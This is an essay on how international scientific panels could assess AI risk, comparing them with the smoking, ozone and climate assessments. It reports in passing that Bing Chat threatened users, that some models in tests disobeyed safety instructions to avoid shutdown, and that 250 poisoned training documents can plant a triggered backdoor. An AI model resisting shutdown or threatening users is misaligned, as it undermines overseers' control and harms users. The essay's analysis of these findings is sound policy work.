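More academic research does not fill the gaps in evidence about AI. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) noted that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had received over 25,000 submissions that year. Yet researchers still had very little evidence on what people use the main AI models for.

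Companies also have reasons to keep quiet when something goes wrong. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that Microsoft fixed the faults but never publicly explained what caused them. In some cases the evidence may not exist. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

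Panels can get some of this evidence from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. A system card usually describes the developer's own safety tests and the safeguards it has added. These reports are detailed and timely, but the developer chooses the tests and decides what to publish.

Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff have no product to sell, can run their own tests. But the UN panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some checks also require deeper access. For example, researchers can train a program to estimate from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest, but for a closed model they need the developer's cooperation.

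Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company, could fill part of this gap. They could see unreleased models and tests that the company never publishes. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Both promises are voluntary. The evaluators would help a panel only if they could publish their findings, or at least report them to the panel, without the company's approval.

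Pouget and colleagues proposed "trusted intermediaries" to collect test results, usage statistics and observed effects from several companies. The intermediaries would remove names and commercial secrets, combine the data and pass them on. Governments could require companies to report, or give legal protection to those that did. A panel would then have more evidence, but readers would have to trust the intermediary because they could not check the original data.

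Another option, from the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), is for each government to collect and analyse its own country's data using a common framework, and for the UN to combine the results. The World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks in this way. This approach could work for harms that people report to the police, hospitals or consumer agencies. It would reveal less about the most advanced models, because a few companies in a few countries build them and most governments lack the staff to assess them.

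When anyone can download a model, even its developer cannot see how people use it. Panels will have to rely on incident reports, which the OECD and MIT already collect.

### Observed harm and forecast harm

The 1964 committee assessed a harm that had already killed many thousands of people. The AI panels also assess some existing harms, such as sexualised deepfakes of children, but their gravest warnings are about what future systems might do.

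A panel can do useful work on a subject that depends on forecasts. The 1985 ozone assessment was largely a forecast, and it helped governments negotiate. Scientists could measure chemical reactions in a laboratory, put the results into a model of the atmosphere and compare the model with the real ozone layer. Their estimates of the eventual ozone loss had varied widely, but they broadly agreed on how to improve them. AI researchers have no comparable model for predicting how much harm a more capable system would do.

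In *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there is no past data to check such estimates against.

Casper and colleagues answer that a lack of past disasters can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings. This is a good argument against treating a clean record as proof of safety, but it does not give a probability, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it and still refuse to estimate one.

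Experiments on existing models, such as the tests in which some disobeyed safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, fall between observed harm and pure forecast. A panel that predicts a catastrophe from that result has to assume that models would behave the same way outside the laboratory, that later models would be capable of serious harm, and that people would fail to stop them. The panel could rate its confidence in the result and in each assumption separately, so that readers could see that the result rests on experiments while the last assumption rests on judgement about untested systems.

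Other experiments lead to firmer findings. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) reported that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could let an attacker trigger unwanted behaviour. Other researchers can repeat that test, but they cannot yet test a claim about a system that may exist in 2030.

### What experts disagree about

More data can settle a dispute if the two sides disagree about the data. To find out whether they do, Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, a popular series on science and technology, in *Why They Disagree* (2025). They used several AI language models to break each speaker's argument into statements of current fact, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values, and then to compare optimists with pessimists and look for points on which their arguments were incompatible.

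Eighty-two percent of the 9,182 pairs of arguments on whether AI could destroy humanity contradicted each other, compared with 37 percent on AI's effect on jobs and 26 percent on its effect on human relationships. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. On human survival and jobs, they mostly disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the dangers of AI are manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI indefinitely. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

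Some disputes depend more on values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, cites evidence that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman questions whether relief from an artificial partner is the good people were hoping for, but he does not dispute her measurements. A panel could confirm the measurements without narrowing their disagreement.

The study covers only guests on one podcast, who may be unusually opinionated, and AI models did most of the classifying. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, which the models had to infer. But two human coders checked the arguments of 30 speakers, and the main result fits an earlier project, cited by Koçak and colleagues, in which experts with opposing views on AI risk worked together for months and their views moved little closer.

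*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives a rough idea of how such views are distributed. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 researchers and engineers, and the 111 replies fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

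About 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43 percent thought people generally overstated those risks. Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6 on a five-point scale, where five meant strong agreement that the risks were overstated. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Field suggests that explaining these ideas better might help, but people who were already worried may have read more about the subject.

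The survey had a response rate of 10 percent and included only about ten safety researchers, so it is weak evidence of what the whole field thinks. It is still a useful warning that a panel made up mostly of safety researchers could sincerely agree on a conclusion that many other AI researchers would reject.

Smoking researchers also disagreed about causes, but they could test many rival explanations by comparing similar smokers and non-smokers. LeCun and Yampolskiy can test their views on the pace of AI progress by waiting and measuring, but without a catastrophic failure, it is much harder to test whether people could recover from one.

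### Is a panel useful without consensus?

Pouget and colleagues praised the first AI Safety Report for describing the risks soberly while acknowledging major uncertainties and disputes. In their view, progress on problems such as climate change has required a shared understanding of the science, though that understanding does not guarantee that governments will cooperate. They also warned that governments are most likely to distort the parts of a report that assign likelihoods to future scenarios, which is a reason to leave those parts to independent scientists.

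Pouget and colleagues considered a lighter role for governments, based on the UN's committee on radiation. Governments supply that committee with data, commission its reports and comment on drafts, but do not approve them. The General Assembly then acknowledges the reports by resolution. Pouget and colleagues expected this to work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids questions about the technology's economic benefits. The UN nonetheless chose a design for its AI panel that is closer to the radiation committee's than to the IPCC's.

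Bommasani wants researchers to go beyond collecting evidence, which the AI Safety Report does well, and build agreement about what it means. When he wrote, before the UN panel existed, he thought no institution was doing this. He proposed that NeurIPS take on the task with a permanent working group, debates, and surveys of researchers before and after the conference. The conference's size is an advantage, with more than 16,000 people attending in 2024, but many of them work for AI companies, which also provide much of its funding. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS could manage this conflict of interest with rules like those it uses for reviewing papers, although the companies have more at stake in a government policy than in most papers.

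He answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by pointing out that climate scientists once disagreed strongly too. People with opposing views can also agree on how to investigate a question. For example, experts dispute how dangerous it is to release a powerful model for anyone to download, but many of them accept that the right measure is marginal risk, the danger the model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

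People who agree on a method can still disagree about policy. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, uses marginal risk to argue that governments should keep their existing rules until researchers understand how much danger AI adds. Someone else could accept the same measure but want precautions in the meantime.

Other critics fear that a panel would promote one school of thought. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, responded to the Bletchley summit with *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, which accuses the IPCC of exaggerating the dangers of climate change, pressuring sceptics to conform and letting governments fill author teams with scientists who share their ideology.

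Climate assessments have sometimes erred on the side of caution, which is hard to reconcile with the first charge. The worry about selection is more serious, and it applies to the AI Safety Report, whose chair picks the writers. The Institute also feared that an AI panel might one day have to approve models before companies could sell them, but neither body has that power.

A panel also risks agreeing too early. If a panel had adopted many experts' low expectations of AI's abstract reasoning as a firm finding in late 2024, OpenAI's o3 results would have disproved the finding within weeks.

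The American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, published a more practical criticism. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) argues that international bodies that work by consensus cannot keep up with a fast-changing technology or respond quickly to a crisis. The UN panel has since produced a brief ten weeks after a major incident, which is fast for the UN but slow for a company that needs to fix a security flaw. The article also doubts that the UN could pay for the panel without American support. Other donors have supported it so far, but none has to continue.

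### The evidence dilemma

A panel might also do harm if governments wait for it to reach agreement before they act. Casper and colleagues argue that politicians and companies often use calls for "evidence-based policy" to delay regulation. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of large AI models in 2024, he said that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Bommasani and 16 colleagues had also argued that year that governments should have strong evidence of the risks before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse.

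Casper and colleagues reply that whether weak evidence justifies delay depends on the type of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do, for instance by banning a use of AI. *Process* regulation governs how they work, for instance by requiring them to register large models or report accidents. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

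One paper lists 15 process rules, including independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025. Britain, Canada and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute for AI.

This distinction eases the dilemma, because governments can choose their first step according to how much harm a mistake would do. An unnecessary registration rule would make some companies fill in forms needlessly until the government repealed it, whereas a mistaken ban could deprive people of a useful product for years. Developers object that process rules are a burden and may lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of the work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information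 persuaded lawmakers to pass them.

The ozone and climate treaties support part of Casper and colleagues' case, since governments signed both before scientists were certain of the cause. Their comparison of today's calls for evidence with those of the tobacco industry is less convincing. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". By then the Surgeon General's committee had reported that smoking caused lung cancer. No panel has reached a comparable finding about an AI catastrophe, so someone who asks for more evidence now may simply be unsure.

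The UN panel described similar ways to get better evidence, such as monitoring AI systems after release, and then called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Its members can recommend better measurement without breaking their rule against prescribing policy, but only governments can require companies to provide the data.

### Possible reforms

Short updates are the most direct way to keep an assessment from going out of date. In the *Second Key Update*, for example, Bengio and colleagues reported that the number of companies with a published framework for managing the risks of their most advanced models had more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12.

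A text written more quickly usually gets less scrutiny. The writers thanked three people besides the report's own advisers for comments on the update, whereas dozens of organisations reviewed the 2026 edition. Readers may also wrongly assume that nothing has changed in the subjects an update leaves out. A one-page list of the earlier findings that still hold would help, and would take much less work than a new report.

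Panels could also publish dissent. If the UN panel printed the number of members who supported each main finding, with a short explanation from those who did not, a minister could tell how much agreement it meant by "broad consensus". The classification that Koçak and colleagues used would make those explanations more informative by showing whether a member rejected a finding because of a forecast or a value judgement. New evidence could change the member's mind only if the objection rested on a forecast.

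Companies could quote an AI panel's dissents to argue for delay, as the tobacco industry did with disagreement among scientists. The 1964 committee's unanimity gave the industry less to quote, but it also hid most members' view that smoking was addictive. AI researchers already disagree in public every week, so an AI panel would gain little by hiding its own disagreements.

For forecasts, an AI panel could question experts separately and give more weight to the more accurate ones, as the 2019 study of ice sheets did. To test their accuracy, it could ask them to predict benchmark scores or the number of reported cyberattacks a year ahead, then compare the predictions with what happened. Single survey questions about when human-level AI will arrive are less useful. According to Field, the answers depend on how the question defines human-level AI, and the release of ChatGPT changed them considerably.

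Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to the rarest outcomes, because an expert who predicts next year's test scores well may have no special insight into human extinction. Forecasts would be most valuable for disputes like the one between LeCun and Yampolskiy over the pace of progress, where it will be clear within a few years who was closer.

Bommasani's most practical suggestion is to begin with narrow technical questions. European law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with methods that reflect "the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on which tests qualify. A panel could judge which tests measure what they are meant to measure, how reliable they are and what they cost. If it found no adequate test for biological risks, funders would know to pay for the development of one.

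Governments also need to decide which models a rule should cover. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Regulators can measure this number fairly reliably, but it is a poor indicator of danger, because a smaller model can be more harmful than a larger one. Data on how people use a model may be a better indicator but are harder to collect.

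Researchers disagree about computing thresholds partly because they have different rules in mind. Casper and colleagues defend them for registration, where a wrongly included company only does some extra paperwork, but would want a careful study of costs and benefits before using one to restrict a model. A panel could therefore recommend different measures for different purposes, much as the ozone scientists gave negotiators a common scale for comparing chemicals while the total damage was still in dispute. The panel would have to review any computing threshold often, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.
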